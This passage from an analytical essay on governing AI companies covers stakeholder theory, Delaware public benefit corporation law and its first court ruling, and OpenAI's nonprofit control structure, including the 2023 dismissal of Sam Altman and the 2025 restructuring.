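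Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who developed the economic approach to corporate law, made a different objection in *The Economic Structure of Corporate Law* (1991). They argued, much as Berle had told Dodd, that a manager who must serve two masters is answerable to neither. The manager can justify a fall in profits by saying the company was looking after its workers, and justify layoffs by saying it was looking after its investors.

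In a passage quoted by Kovvali (2023), Easterbrook and Fischel preferred to change the prices companies face. A tax on each ton of pollution, for example, gives a profit-seeking company a reason to pollute less. They thought making companies less devoted to profit would produce less wealth and less social good. Their approach works best when the government can measure a harm and charge for it. It is less suited to rare disasters, because no one knows the right price beforehand and the company may be unable to pay afterward.

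### What executives bargained for

There is good evidence on what managers do when the law lets them protect people other than shareholders. Since the 1980s, more than thirty American states have passed constituency statutes, which allow directors to consider employees, customers, suppliers and local communities when deciding whether to sell the company. *For Whom Corporate Leaders Bargain* (Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita, 2021) examines 110 sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019, each worth at least $50 million. All the companies came from 17 states with such laws.

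Private equity firms borrow heavily to buy companies and have strong reasons to cut costs afterward. Earlier research found that employment at public companies fell by 13% in the two years after such a purchase, relative to similar companies. So employees had a lot to lose, and the directors had legal permission and time to bargain for them. Half the sales took more than 172 days from first contact to signing, and the sellers got the buyer to raise its price in 78% of all the sales.

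| Group | What the sellers' leaders obtained |
|---|---|
| Shareholders | A median premium of 25% over the earlier share price |
| Top executives | A median of $13.05 million per team for their shares, plus $8.05 million in other payments |
| Outside directors | A median of $0.98 million per board, on top of gains on their own shares |
| Employees | Limits on firing in 3% of deals; temporary protection of pay and benefits for those who stayed, usually for a year, in 68% |
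| Local communities | A pledge to keep the headquarters in place in 8% of deals, and to continue local investment or giving in 4% |
| Customers | One promise, to keep following an existing privacy policy |
| Suppliers, creditors and the environment | Nothing in any deal |

Even these promises were weaker than they looked, because 94% of the agreements expressly barred employees and other outsiders from enforcing anything in them. Five deals contained some provision about jobs after the sale, and all five denied workers the right to enforce it.

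Bebchuk and colleagues found much the same pattern in 37 deals in states whose statutes explicitly reject shareholder priority, which suggests that directors were not just misreading the law as requiring them to put shareholders first. They concluded that corporate leaders had no incentive to protect anyone else beyond what served shareholders. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) had already urged people who care about workers and communities to stop relying on executives' discretion, partly because that reliance distracts from the need for legislation.

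The study covers only completed sales, so it would miss a board that used its statute to turn a buyer away and save jobs. A sale is also a hard test, because many of the people negotiating will soon leave and have little reason to worry about the company's later relations with its staff. The negotiators in the study also had a great deal of their own money at stake. The results are strong evidence that giving people with a financial stake permission to be generous achieves very little, but weaker evidence about people with no shares and a binding duty.

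### Directors as referees

The best reply to the two-masters objection comes from the economist Margaret Blair and the law professor Lynn Stout. *A Team Production Theory of Corporate Law* (Blair and Stout, 1999) starts from a problem that arises when several groups make something together. Suppose engineers spend years learning systems that only their company uses, while investors pay for equipment that has no resale value. Nobody can tell how much of the eventual profit came from each group. If the groups fix their shares in advance, each is tempted to slack off and rely on the others' work. If they wait to divide the profit, they waste time and money fighting over it.

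Blair and Stout's solution, which they called a mediating hierarchy, is for everyone to hand control to a board that none of them commands. The board divides the proceeds and settles disputes. Because no group can use it to exploit the others, all of them can safely commit their skills or money. Bratton, in *Team Production Revisited* (2021), finds that the model still describes companies well, even though shareholders have gained a good deal of power since 1999.

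In *Director Accountability and the Mediating Role of the Corporate Board*, Blair and Stout (2001) looked to experiments on cooperation to explain why directors who answer to no one would do the job properly. In a typical game, each player earns more by acting selfishly, but the group earns more if everyone cooperates. By changing only the social setting, researchers have produced anything from nearly universal cooperation to almost none. People cooperate more when someone in authority tells them to, when they see the other players as part of their own group, and when they expect others to cooperate. They cooperate less as the reward for selfishness grows. In one analysis, doubling that reward reduced cooperation by as much as 16%.

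Blair and Stout concluded that directors should receive a flat fee, or at least that paying them in stock makes it harder for them to mediate. Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy had argued in 1990 that chief executives should hold a lot of stock so that they would work to raise its value. Each proposal is reasonable for the job it addresses, since a stake in the share price encourages effort but also biases a mediator toward shareholders.

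The experiments show that people can be trustworthy without a financial reason. But a laboratory game is very different from a board vote worth billions of dollars, and people cooperate less when they have to give up more to do it. Blair and Stout also conceded that courts can't judge how fairly a board has balanced the groups, because outsiders can't measure what each contributed. Once each group gets enough to keep it from leaving, the division of the rest may depend on "what the directors had for breakfast". Courts can still punish self-dealing and require careful procedure.

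The model has a larger gap as an account of a public trustee. A board has an economic reason to treat engineers and lenders decently because they can leave. Someone harmed by a misused AI system never joined the company and has nothing to withdraw. Blair and Stout say the board should consider any group that bears significant risks, but their mechanism doesn't give it much reason to. The experiments are discouraging here too, since directors are likely to be kindest to people they regard as colleagues. A board could settle disputes among insiders fairly while all of them profit at the public's expense.

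### What "neutral" means

Suppose a director has the deciding vote on whether an AI company releases a new model now or in six months. Releasing it now would earn the shareholders an extra $600 million and give users benefits worth $300 million, but it would also create a small chance that somebody would use the model to cause a disaster costing outsiders $500 billion. Six more months of work on safeguards would remove that risk.

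"Neutral" can mean having no stake in the outcome. A director meets this standard if she owns no shares, receives a flat fee and doesn't hope for a job at the company. She could still decide very badly. She might vote to release a model without looking into the risks because she finds the safety report tedious or thinks the public's fears are silly.

Neutrality can also mean giving each claim its due weight. The director would then compare the $900 million gained by an early release with the expected harm, which is the probability of disaster multiplied by $500 billion. The two are equal when the probability is about 1 in 556. If the company's testers put the risk at 1 in 500, the expected harm is $1 billion and she should wait. If they put it at 1 in 600, the expected harm is about $830 million and she should vote for release. A director with $5 million in company shares could do this calculation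 honestly and vote against her own interest.

But nobody can estimate the risk of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to tell 1 in 500 from 1 in 600, so the director has to use her judgment, and owning shares is likely to influence it. The calculation also treats a dollar lost by an investor as equal to a dollar of harm to a stranger, which many people would dispute, especially if the harm includes deaths.

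Finally, a trustee can be neutral in the sense of having no aims of her own, like a civil servant who carries out the policies of whichever party wins the election. Suppose the company has a rule that it may release any model whose estimated risk is below 1 in 400, and the testers' estimate is 1 in 500. A director with no aims of her own follows the rule and votes for release, even though she would wait if she weighed the claims herself. Without a rule, she would have no basis for deciding. In this sense, a trustee whose job is to advance a mission such as AI safety isn't neutral, even if she has no money at stake and listens to everybody.

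Berle and Means mainly meant neutrality in weighing claims, since their technocrats were to balance different groups' shares according to public policy. Their contrast with "private cupidity" suggests that the technocrats should also have no personal stake. The technocrats would need to have no aims of their own only if a government set the policy, as it does on Bratton and Wachter's corporatist reading. Where no government has set it, a trustee can't avoid having a view of the public good, but can state that view in advance so that other people can compare it with what the trustee does.

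### Five conditions

The conditions below describe when outsiders have reason to expect a trustee to act neutrally. A good person might do so under almost any arrangement, even if these conditions are not met. Each condition responds to a weakness in Berle's argument or in the replies to his critics.

| Condition | What it requires | The problem it responds to |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No group whose claims the trustee weighs, and no executive whose plans the trustee reviews, can choose, remove or pressure the trustee. | Shareholders or a takeover bidder can replace a manager who puts the public first. |
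| Disinterest | The trustee has no personal gain or loss, in money or career, riding on the decision. | Executives who sold their companies did well for themselves and got little for employees. |
| A duty to weigh all affected claims | The trustee has a legal obligation to consider everyone the decision materially affects, including people with no ties to the company. | Constituency statutes only gave permission, and a mediating board has little reason to consider strangers. |
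| Competence with information | The trustee understands the technology and the business well enough to judge, and can get the facts without relying on managers to select them. | Friedman asked how an executive could know what serves the public. |
| Enforceability | Someone other than the trustee can discover a breach of duty and has the legal power to correct it or remove the trustee. | A manager with two masters can play one off against the other, and employees couldn't enforce the promises made to them. |

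The conditions are hard to meet together. The people who understand frontier AI best often own shares in the companies that build it or have worked for them, so a competent trustee may not be disinterested.

Independence and enforceability conflict more directly, because anyone who can punish a trustee for a bad decision can also use that power to deter a good one. If shareholders could sue whenever a delay cost them money, a sensible trustee would put shareholders first. If nobody can sue or remove the trustee, Berle's objection to Dodd applies in full. Blair and Stout chose independence and accepted that courts could not review how the board balanced competing claims, while Easterbrook and Fischel preferred accountability, even though managers would then answer only to shareholders.

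Careful design can reduce the conflict. The power to enforce can go to a court or a public official with no claim on the company. The enforcer can review the trustee's process rather than her decision, checking whether she read the safety evidence, heard from the people at risk and gave her reasons in writing. The rules can allow removal for neglect or self-dealing but not for an unpopular vote. Judges in many countries work under roughly these terms, with secure tenure, written reasons and appeals.

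Whoever enforces the trustees' duties also needs independence, knowledge and a reason to act. An elected attorney general, for instance, may not want to drive a large employer out of the state. Adding another official to watch the attorney general creates the same problem with that official, unless the public can eventually vote somebody out. Friedman wanted trustees to be chosen through a political process. If private parties choose them instead, the public has to be involved later, through whoever enforces the trustees' duties.

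## Public benefit corporations and the duty to balance interests

Berle and Means hoped that the controllers of large companies would end up "balancing a variety of claims" from different groups. Delaware's rules for public benefit corporations (PBCs) come much closer to that wording than ordinary company law does. Constituency statutes merely allow directors to consider outsiders' interests, whereas a PBC's directors must balance those interests and a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns.

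### What the Delaware statute requires

The Delaware General Assembly created the public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2013. The current rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*. Ordinary corporate law applies to a PBC except where these sections change it. They don't change who elects the board, so shareholders keep that power unless the charter gives it to someone else.

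A company becomes a PBC by stating in its charter that it is one and naming at least one specific public benefit (section 362). Almost any benefit to people other than the shareholders qualifies, whether artistic, religious, economic or scientific, and so does reducing harm to them. Variant's *AI Governance*, an essay by an investment fund, cites Veeva, a software company that promises to make the industries it serves "more productive", and Vital Farms, an egg seller whose six listed benefits include "bringing joy to our customers". Anthropic names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, but a board could describe either releasing a model or holding it back as responsible. Berle and Means expected the community to put forward its own demands, but in a PBC the company writes them.

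Section 365 requires directors to balance interests but does not assign them weights or an order of priority. It treats directors who attempt this as having met their duties to the company and its shareholders if they informed themselves first, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) describes this protection as a business judgment rule in statutory form.

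In the earlier example of a model release, a 1 in 500 chance of disaster made the expected harm slightly larger than the gains, so a director who weighed every dollar equally would wait. A disinterested board that reads the safety report, discusses everyone's interests and decides to wait has met its duty. It would almost certainly have met its duty if it had decided to release the model instead, because many sensible people would approve a gamble that close.

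Under the same section, directors owe no duty to the people whose interests they are balancing. In *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, Dammann (2024) imagines a company whose charter promises to support the economy of a particular city. If the company ignores the promise, the city can't sue.

Shareholders can sue, but they would struggle to recover damages from the directors. Neglecting the public benefit often costs shareholders nothing, so they have no loss to claim. Many charters also shield directors from damages for carelessness. That protection still applies when a director fails to balance interests, unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict for this purpose.

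At least once every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects (section 366). The board chooses the objectives and standards, reports the facts and assesses its own success. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider certify its performance unless its charter or bylaws require it. Variant cites studies that found that benefit corporations report inconsistently and often not at all.

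### Dropping the status

A PBC can turn back into an ordinary corporation by amending its charter, which takes a board resolution and a simple majority of the outstanding voting shares. Converting in either direction used to take a supermajority. Delaware at first required 90% of the shares to approve a conversion into a PBC, and Dammann reports that it lowered this to two-thirds in 2015. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), amendments in 2020 abolished the supermajority requirements for both kinds of conversion. They also ended the appraisal rights that had let objecting shareholders demand a court-assessed price for their shares in these conversions.

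The amendments made the PBC form easier to adopt but also made it a weaker commitment. Dammann counted one listed PBC at the end of 2019 and eighteen at the end of 2022. The new rules can't explain all of that increase, because more than a thousand companies of all kinds went public in the boom year of 2021.

A company can still write a higher voting threshold into its charter, but it must draft the clause carefully. Variant describes a 2024 case about The Trade Desk, an advertising company whose charter required a two-thirds vote for certain changes. A Delaware judge let the company move its incorporation to Nevada with a simple majority vote because the clause didn't mention moving to another state.

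### Who can sue, and what listing changes

Shareholders can enforce the balancing duty only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares (section 367). If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

Suppose a PBC is worth $1.5 trillion. While it is private, a lawsuit takes 2% of the shares, or $30 billion worth. Only founders, very large investors or a coalition of them could bring one. Once the company lists, $2 million is enough. That is one fifteen-thousandth of the earlier amount, or one share in every 750,000. Two hundred people with $10,000 each could qualify together. (The 2% test is the easier one only for listed companies worth less than $100 million.)

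Listing therefore matters most to small shareholders, including employees and campaigners. An AI safety charity that could never afford 2% of a frontier developer might be able to buy $2 million of its shares. But it would be suing as a shareholder, and the directors would keep all their protection under section 365. OpenAI's PBC isn't listed yet, so the 2% test still applies to its shareholders.

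When a company goes public, people who own no shares gain no right to sue. They can read the prospectus it must publish before selling shares, but that document is for investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic’s prospectus contains little about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus.

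A stock market listing can also put a company's PBC status at risk, because it exposes the company to hostile takeovers. Dammann points out that a buyer with a majority of the votes could drop the status, and the PBC statute doesn't provide any special control shares to prevent this.

### The first court decision

Delaware's courts issued their first written decision on the duties of PBC directors in July 2026, thirteen years after the state introduced the form. The case, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. Cooley, which gives the fullest account, reports that in early 2025 MPower was short of money and had to hold at least $17 million in cash under the terms of its debt. Two lenders, who already owned about a quarter of its common stock, offered a rescue. The deal would let them convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared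 with the $15.50 investors had paid in 2021, and could leave them with about 85% of the company. Three independent directors looked into alternatives and approved the deal. Other shareholders sued, arguing that the directors had not searched thoroughly enough for alternatives.

When directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation sell control of it, the *Revlon* rule, named after a 1986 case, requires them to seek the best price reasonably available for shareholders. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule can't bind PBC directors, because they have to balance other interests against the price. He then dismissed the suit under section 365. The shareholders had conceded that the three directors were disinterested and had challenged only the search for a better financial deal. They had not alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people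 affected.

Cook left open whether courts should review the sale of a PBC more strictly than its everyday decisions. According to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, he also suggested that MPower's directors would have passed a stricter test.

The ruling should help a board that wants to turn down money for the sake of a mission. MPower's directors weren't in that position, and the court never had to decide whether they had given students' interests any weight. As Cooley observes, they won because the shareholders hadn't alleged a failure to balance interests, not because the record showed that the directors had balanced them. So the first time the duty was tested, it protected directors from shareholders. Greco and Guarnera now advise boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of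 the three interests. That might get directors to think harder about outsiders, or it might only change what their lawyers write in the minutes.

### How PBCs have behaved

There are few listed PBCs to study. In 2026 Weil, another law firm, put the number at nearly two dozen, including some still planning to list. Dammann examined the charters of all nineteen, excluding shell companies, that had traded publicly by the end of 2023. He compared seventeen of them with 340 ordinary Delaware corporations of similar size that had been listed for the same number of years.

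Only four of the nineteen charters required a supermajority to drop PBC status. Thirteen of the other fifteen used supermajorities to protect other parts of the charter, so their lawyers knew how to write such a clause. None of the nineteen made it easier for shareholders to sue over the public benefit. The PBCs' boards and their social and environmental ratings looked much like those of the ordinary companies.

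Dammann is hopeful despite these numbers. Sixteen of the nineteen companies had at least one of three safeguards: a supermajority clause, shares with unequal votes, or certification by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses companies' social and environmental impact. He also found stronger charters where the law firm had more experience with listed PBCs, which suggests that some weak charters reflect the lawyers' inexperience. He concludes that legislators should wait before tightening the law. But the count of sixteen overstates the protection, because unequal votes protect the mission only while the founders believe in it, and certification covers only what a company has already done.

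The PBCs also paid lower dividends and had less debt relative to their assets, as one might expect of companies that hold back money for a mission. The evidence is weak, because Dammann didn't match the companies by industry, and young technology companies tend to pay low dividends whatever their legal form.

The PBC form hasn't deterred private investors. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon studied 295 Delaware PBCs that raised money between 2013 and 2019 in *The Future or Fancy?* (2021). Venture capital funds, including leading mainstream ones, had invested more than $2.5 billion in them. These investors may have been willing to give up some profit, or they may have expected that the mission would never reduce it.

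Elon Musk set up xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, where the reporting rules were stricter than Delaware's. According to The Decoder, xAI had to have an outsider assess its social and environmental impact every year and publish a report. By May 2024, while Musk was in a lawsuit with OpenAI, it had dropped the status. CNBC discovered the change in state records and reported it in 2025, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. Few people seem to have noticed before then, and Fortune (2025) still described xAI as a PBC a year after the change. Variant reports that xAI never published the required progress reports.

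In 2024, Microsoft hired the chief executive and most of the staff of Inflection, another AI developer. Variant notes that this left behind a PBC with a charter promise to improve "human well-being and productivity". A charter binds the company but does not stop its employees from taking their knowledge elsewhere.

### Permission and obligation

Defenders of the public benefit corporation can cite the case of Craigslist, which was an ordinary for-profit company. To keep the site mission-driven, its founders adopted a poison pill, which made it very expensive for eBay, an unwelcome shareholder, to buy more stock. In 2010 a Delaware court struck the pill down, holding that the directors of an ordinary for-profit company can't protect its culture at the shareholders' expense.

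Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is a larger example. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis asks what Twitter's directors could have done if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate. Musk had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth, so refusing would have breached their duties. After *Drakes Landing*, the directors of a PBC could refuse such an offer with much less legal risk. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) goes further, reading the decision as confirming that PBC directors "can and must" balance interests.

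Critics reply that a duty to balance interests doesn't oblige directors ever to favor the public. McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that a benefit corporation can treat the public as "a mere pretext" while it pursues profit, and that its stated purpose, duties and disclosures would do little to stop it. Jones, in *Public Benefit and Private Profit*, doubts that investors' restraint will last once capital is scarce, though he accepts that a mission-driven company needs profits to pay for its work.

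The public benefit corporation form adds little in everyday business, where an ordinary board already has wide freedom to be cautious. It adds much more when someone offers to buy the company, because an ordinary board no longer has that freedom. Critics are right that the form never requires a particular outcome. But it imposes a modest procedural obligation, since a board that never looked into the effects on outsiders would have trouble showing that its decision was informed. To enforce that obligation, a shareholder would have to discover the board's failure and care enough to sue.

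### The form against the five conditions

The PBC form by itself meets only one of the five conditions for a neutral public trustee, the duty to weigh all affected claims. That duty covers even people with no ties to the company. Neither constituency statutes nor Blair and Stout's mediating board provides such a duty.

The public benefit corporation form doesn't make directors independent of shareholders, who still elect them and can normally remove them. It also doesn't require disinterest in the sense used here, since a director with a fortune in company stock can still count as disinterested under section 365. Directors have a reason to inform themselves, but the law doesn't require them to understand the technology, nor does it give them a source of information outside management's control.

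Only shareholders can enforce the duty to balance interests, and they are often the people who gain the most when a board neglects the public. A charity with $2 million in shares could be an exception, but its lawsuit would have to overcome the legal protection for directors' judgment, and a majority of shareholders could respond by electing a different board or voting to give up the company's public benefit status. A company that wants its directors to put the public first even when doing so is expensive has to change who elects them.

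## Control by a nonprofit board: OpenAI

OpenAI has never let investors elect its directors. It started as a nonprofit in 2015. When it began raising money from investors in 2019, it left the nonprofit's board in charge of the whole organization. That board dismissed the chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Two state attorneys general then negotiated the present structure, which took effect in October 2025.

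### The capped-profit company

OpenAI's founding certificate ruled out "the private gain of any person", as Latsonas (2026) recounts in *The Punctilio of Humanity*. Sam Altman, one of the founders and later the chief executive, said in a 2017 interview that OpenAI never wanted to make decisions for the benefit of shareholders. By 2019 its leaders expected their planned research to cost billions of dollars and had decided that donations could not pay for it.

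OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the operating agreement that all investors and employees had to accept. Under it, the company's duty to the nonprofit's mission would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

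The nonprofit ran the subsidiary through a management company that it wholly owned, so its board could direct the business as well as choose its managers. The agreement also limited investors' returns to at most 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million under that limit could receive up to $1 billion, and anything more would go to the nonprofit. But a cap that high leaves the ordinary profit motive intact until investors have made very large returns.

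On paper, OpenAI's nonprofit board came closer to Berle's public trustee than the board of a public benefit corporation does. Directors of a public benefit corporation balance the mission against profit, whereas OpenAI's directors had to put the mission first. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce that duty because they supervised the nonprofit that made the decisions.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

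The board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. As an example, Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A part-time board gets most of its information from the chief executive, and these directors had decided that they couldn't rely on what Altman told them.

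Almost everyone the company depended on took Altman's side. Fried and Reiter report in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion that January and now promised them all jobs. Outside investors were pulling out of a plan to buy employees' shares and considering valuing their own stakes at zero. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

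*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. Fried and Reiter, however, think safety was apparently part of the reason, and one former director said the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission. If the review is right, the episode doesn't clearly test whether trustees will give up profit for safety. It does show a more basic problem, which is that the board couldn't make its decision last despite having full legal control.

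### Why legal control failed

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, gives the fullest explanation. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who studied why listed companies tend to shed their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a company and plans to raise its profits by polluting. Small shareholders might each prefer a clean company, but they know their few shares won't decide the outcome, so they sell. The board expects this and starts polluting first, because higher profits raise the share price and keep bidders away.

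Hart and Zingales's remedies move power from shareholders to founders or to boards like those of charities. OpenAI was already controlled by a nonprofit board, and it had no scattered shareholders. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that the pressure came instead from "superstakeholders", who supply something the company can't replace and have a large stake in its future profits.

Salaried employees usually dislike big corporate gambles because they may lose their jobs if the gamble fails and gain little if it succeeds. OpenAI's engineers had more reason to accept one, since they held equity and could find other work at once if it failed. In early 2024 the investment firm Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion in a sale the year before. An engineer whose shares had been worth $1 million now had about $2.8 million, and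 Altman's dismissal had threatened to make the shares worthless. Microsoft also had a stake in the profits, and it supplied the computing power. Altman once said that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

The board could dismiss the chief executive, but it couldn't make 700 employees stay. If they had left for Microsoft, the directors would have controlled an organization with hardly any researchers, and the researchers would have worked for a company with no duty to OpenAI's mission. Even directors who cared only about the mission might therefore have given in. In Blair and Stout's model of the board as a referee, employees' freedom to leave gives directors a reason to treat them fairly, but at OpenAI it gave employees something close to a veto.

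Fried and Reiter worry instead that trustees who answer to no investor and have no money at stake may do too much. In their view, the directors' actions nearly destroyed the company and may also have made it less safe, because Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, whom Fried and Reiter count among its more safety-minded researchers, eventually left to start rival ventures.

Both accounts may be partly right. The superstakeholder theory is speculative about motives, as its proponents admit, and some employees may have signed because they trusted Altman or because the board had explained itself badly. But the independence condition requires a trustee to be free from pressure by every group whose claims it weighs. OpenAI's structure protected the board from shareholders but not from the company's own staff or its main supplier.

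The *Harvard Law Review* chapter considers paying employees in shares whose number depends on the company's safety record. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over everybody's pay. The awards would also typically pay out after about three years, which may be long before a dangerous decision does visible harm. OpenAI could also pay employees in cash, using loans that are cancelled if it keeps to its mission, but few lenders are likely to want those terms.

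### What the attorneys general negotiated

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a typical public benefit corporation and make the nonprofit a separate charity. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, notes that this charity would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control.

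The coalition replied that control would not be enough. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out that PBC directors have the same duty to balance mission and profit no matter who appoints them. If the nonprofit dismissed a director for favoring profit, the replacement would have the same duty and might have to make the same choice on the same facts. The attorneys general would lose power too, because they supervise the nonprofit and have no direct authority over how a PBC board chooses between profit and purpose. In a letter to California that month, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was meeting its legal obligations and would continue to.

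The final deal closed in October. The table compares it with what came before.

| | From 2019 | Proposed in December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nonprofit's role | Manages the business | Makes grants | Appoints and removes the business's directors and oversees safety |
| The mission's priority | Comes before profit in everything | Balanced with profit | The only consideration on safety and security; balanced with profit elsewhere |
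| Investors' returns | Capped | Reportedly uncapped | Uncapped |

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the business. Latsonas puts Microsoft's stake at roughly 27% and says current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. The Foundation's control comes from special Class N shares, not its 26% stake. These shares let it appoint and remove every director. The business also needs the Foundation's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create other shares that vote on directors.

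The deal did little to reduce the pressures of 2023. Employees and Microsoft still hold large stakes, and without the caps they can gain even more. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's computing services.

Delaware's attorney general announced in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) that she did not object to the recapitalization and would receive advance notice of significant governance changes. The memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General requires the business to publish an annual report on its mission and senior managers to be available for quarterly meetings with the office. California must also receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, and it can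 hire experts to review the proposed change at the Foundation's expense.

The most important term requires the business's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". In the earlier example of a model release, a director who counted every dollar equally would release the model at once if the chance of a $500 billion disaster was below 1 in 556. At OpenAI, the director couldn't count the shareholders' $600 million gain. If the users' $300 million gain still counts as part of the mission, the threshold falls to $300 million divided by $500 billion, or 1 in 1,667. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, the same director would release the model at an ordinary PBC but hold it back at OpenAI.

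Berle and Means's neutral technocrats were supposed to balance the claims of different groups, but here one group's claim disappears. This rule is easier to enforce than a duty to balance claims, because a director who cites next quarter's revenue as a reason to skip a safety test has broken it. But a more careful director could say that revenue pays for research that benefits humanity, and it would be hard to prove that this wasn't the real reason.

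Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, thinks the settlement protects the public better than OpenAI's first proposal, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. Delaware Senator Chris Coons praised the settlement in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025) for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving the company the flexibility to compete. Fried and Reiter unintentionally support part of the case for the settlement when they complain that the Foundation's people can still override investors almost without limit, since a supporter of public trustees would want them to have that power.

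Critics compare the restructuring with the 2019 structure, under which the mission came first in every decision. On that basis, Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the restructuring "a major loss for the public", though it values the safety rule that survived. Judgments of the outcome depend mostly on the baseline. The attorneys general got much more than OpenAI first offered, but the public still ended up with less than it had before the restructuring.

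### Who sits on the two boards

When the deal closed, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the board of the business. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under the California memorandum, the committee's chair can't be a director of the business but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

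This overlap undermines the Foundation's power to remove directors who neglect the mission, because most of those voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves. The memorandum's remedy is an annual training session on the directors' duties to each board, which seems weak for such a basic conflict.

At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. According to Not For Private Gain, Taylor replied that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Because the question was about research staff, he may not have meant to describe the nonprofit's whole role. But the attorneys general had fought mainly to preserve the nonprofit's oversight of the business's safety decisions.

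The memorandum gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI added two directors in July 2026 and put both on both boards. On September 9, seven weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the safety committee, and would attend the business's board as an observer without a vote. (The memorandum refers to a "current" Foundation director, and Christiano was a new one, but his appointment seems to meet its purpose.)

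Until 2021, Christiano led research at OpenAI on making AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded a nonprofit in the same field. He also advises the US government's center for testing AI models, where he will now recuse himself from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he warned of a meaningful risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI "in the very near term". He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. His appointment makes the committee more competent and probably harder to reassure, but it doesn't change the majority on the Foundation's board.

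### When the committee and the chief executive disagree

Suppose OpenAI's testers find that a new model is good at planning cyberattacks but falls short of the company's danger thresholds. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rules for severe risks, an internal group of company leaders reviews the results and recommends safeguards. Senior management can accept or reject the advice. Stokel-Walker reports that the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, and in this example the chief executive, Altman, approves it.

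The Safety and Security Committee reviews the same results and objects to the release. The release should then wait, because the memorandum lets the committee require changes, up to halting a release, even where the thresholds would allow it. The committee doesn't have to show that anyone broke the company's rules. The memorandum also calls for a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's safety and security actions.

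Kolter's testimony suggests that this works, at least when the stakes are moderate. At the trial in May 2026 he said the committee had twice formally requested delays and had met no pushback. It had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen had told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The two requested delays are some evidence that it has, but they would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had said which models it held back, for how long and why.

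Suppose Altman refuses, arguing that the dispute is about product quality and is therefore for the business to decide. Outsiders can't tell who would be right, because OpenAI has not published the contract or explained what it counts as "safety and security". The Foundation could go to court over the contract or remove the business's directors, but either step would probably need the support of the full Foundation board, where those directors hold a majority.

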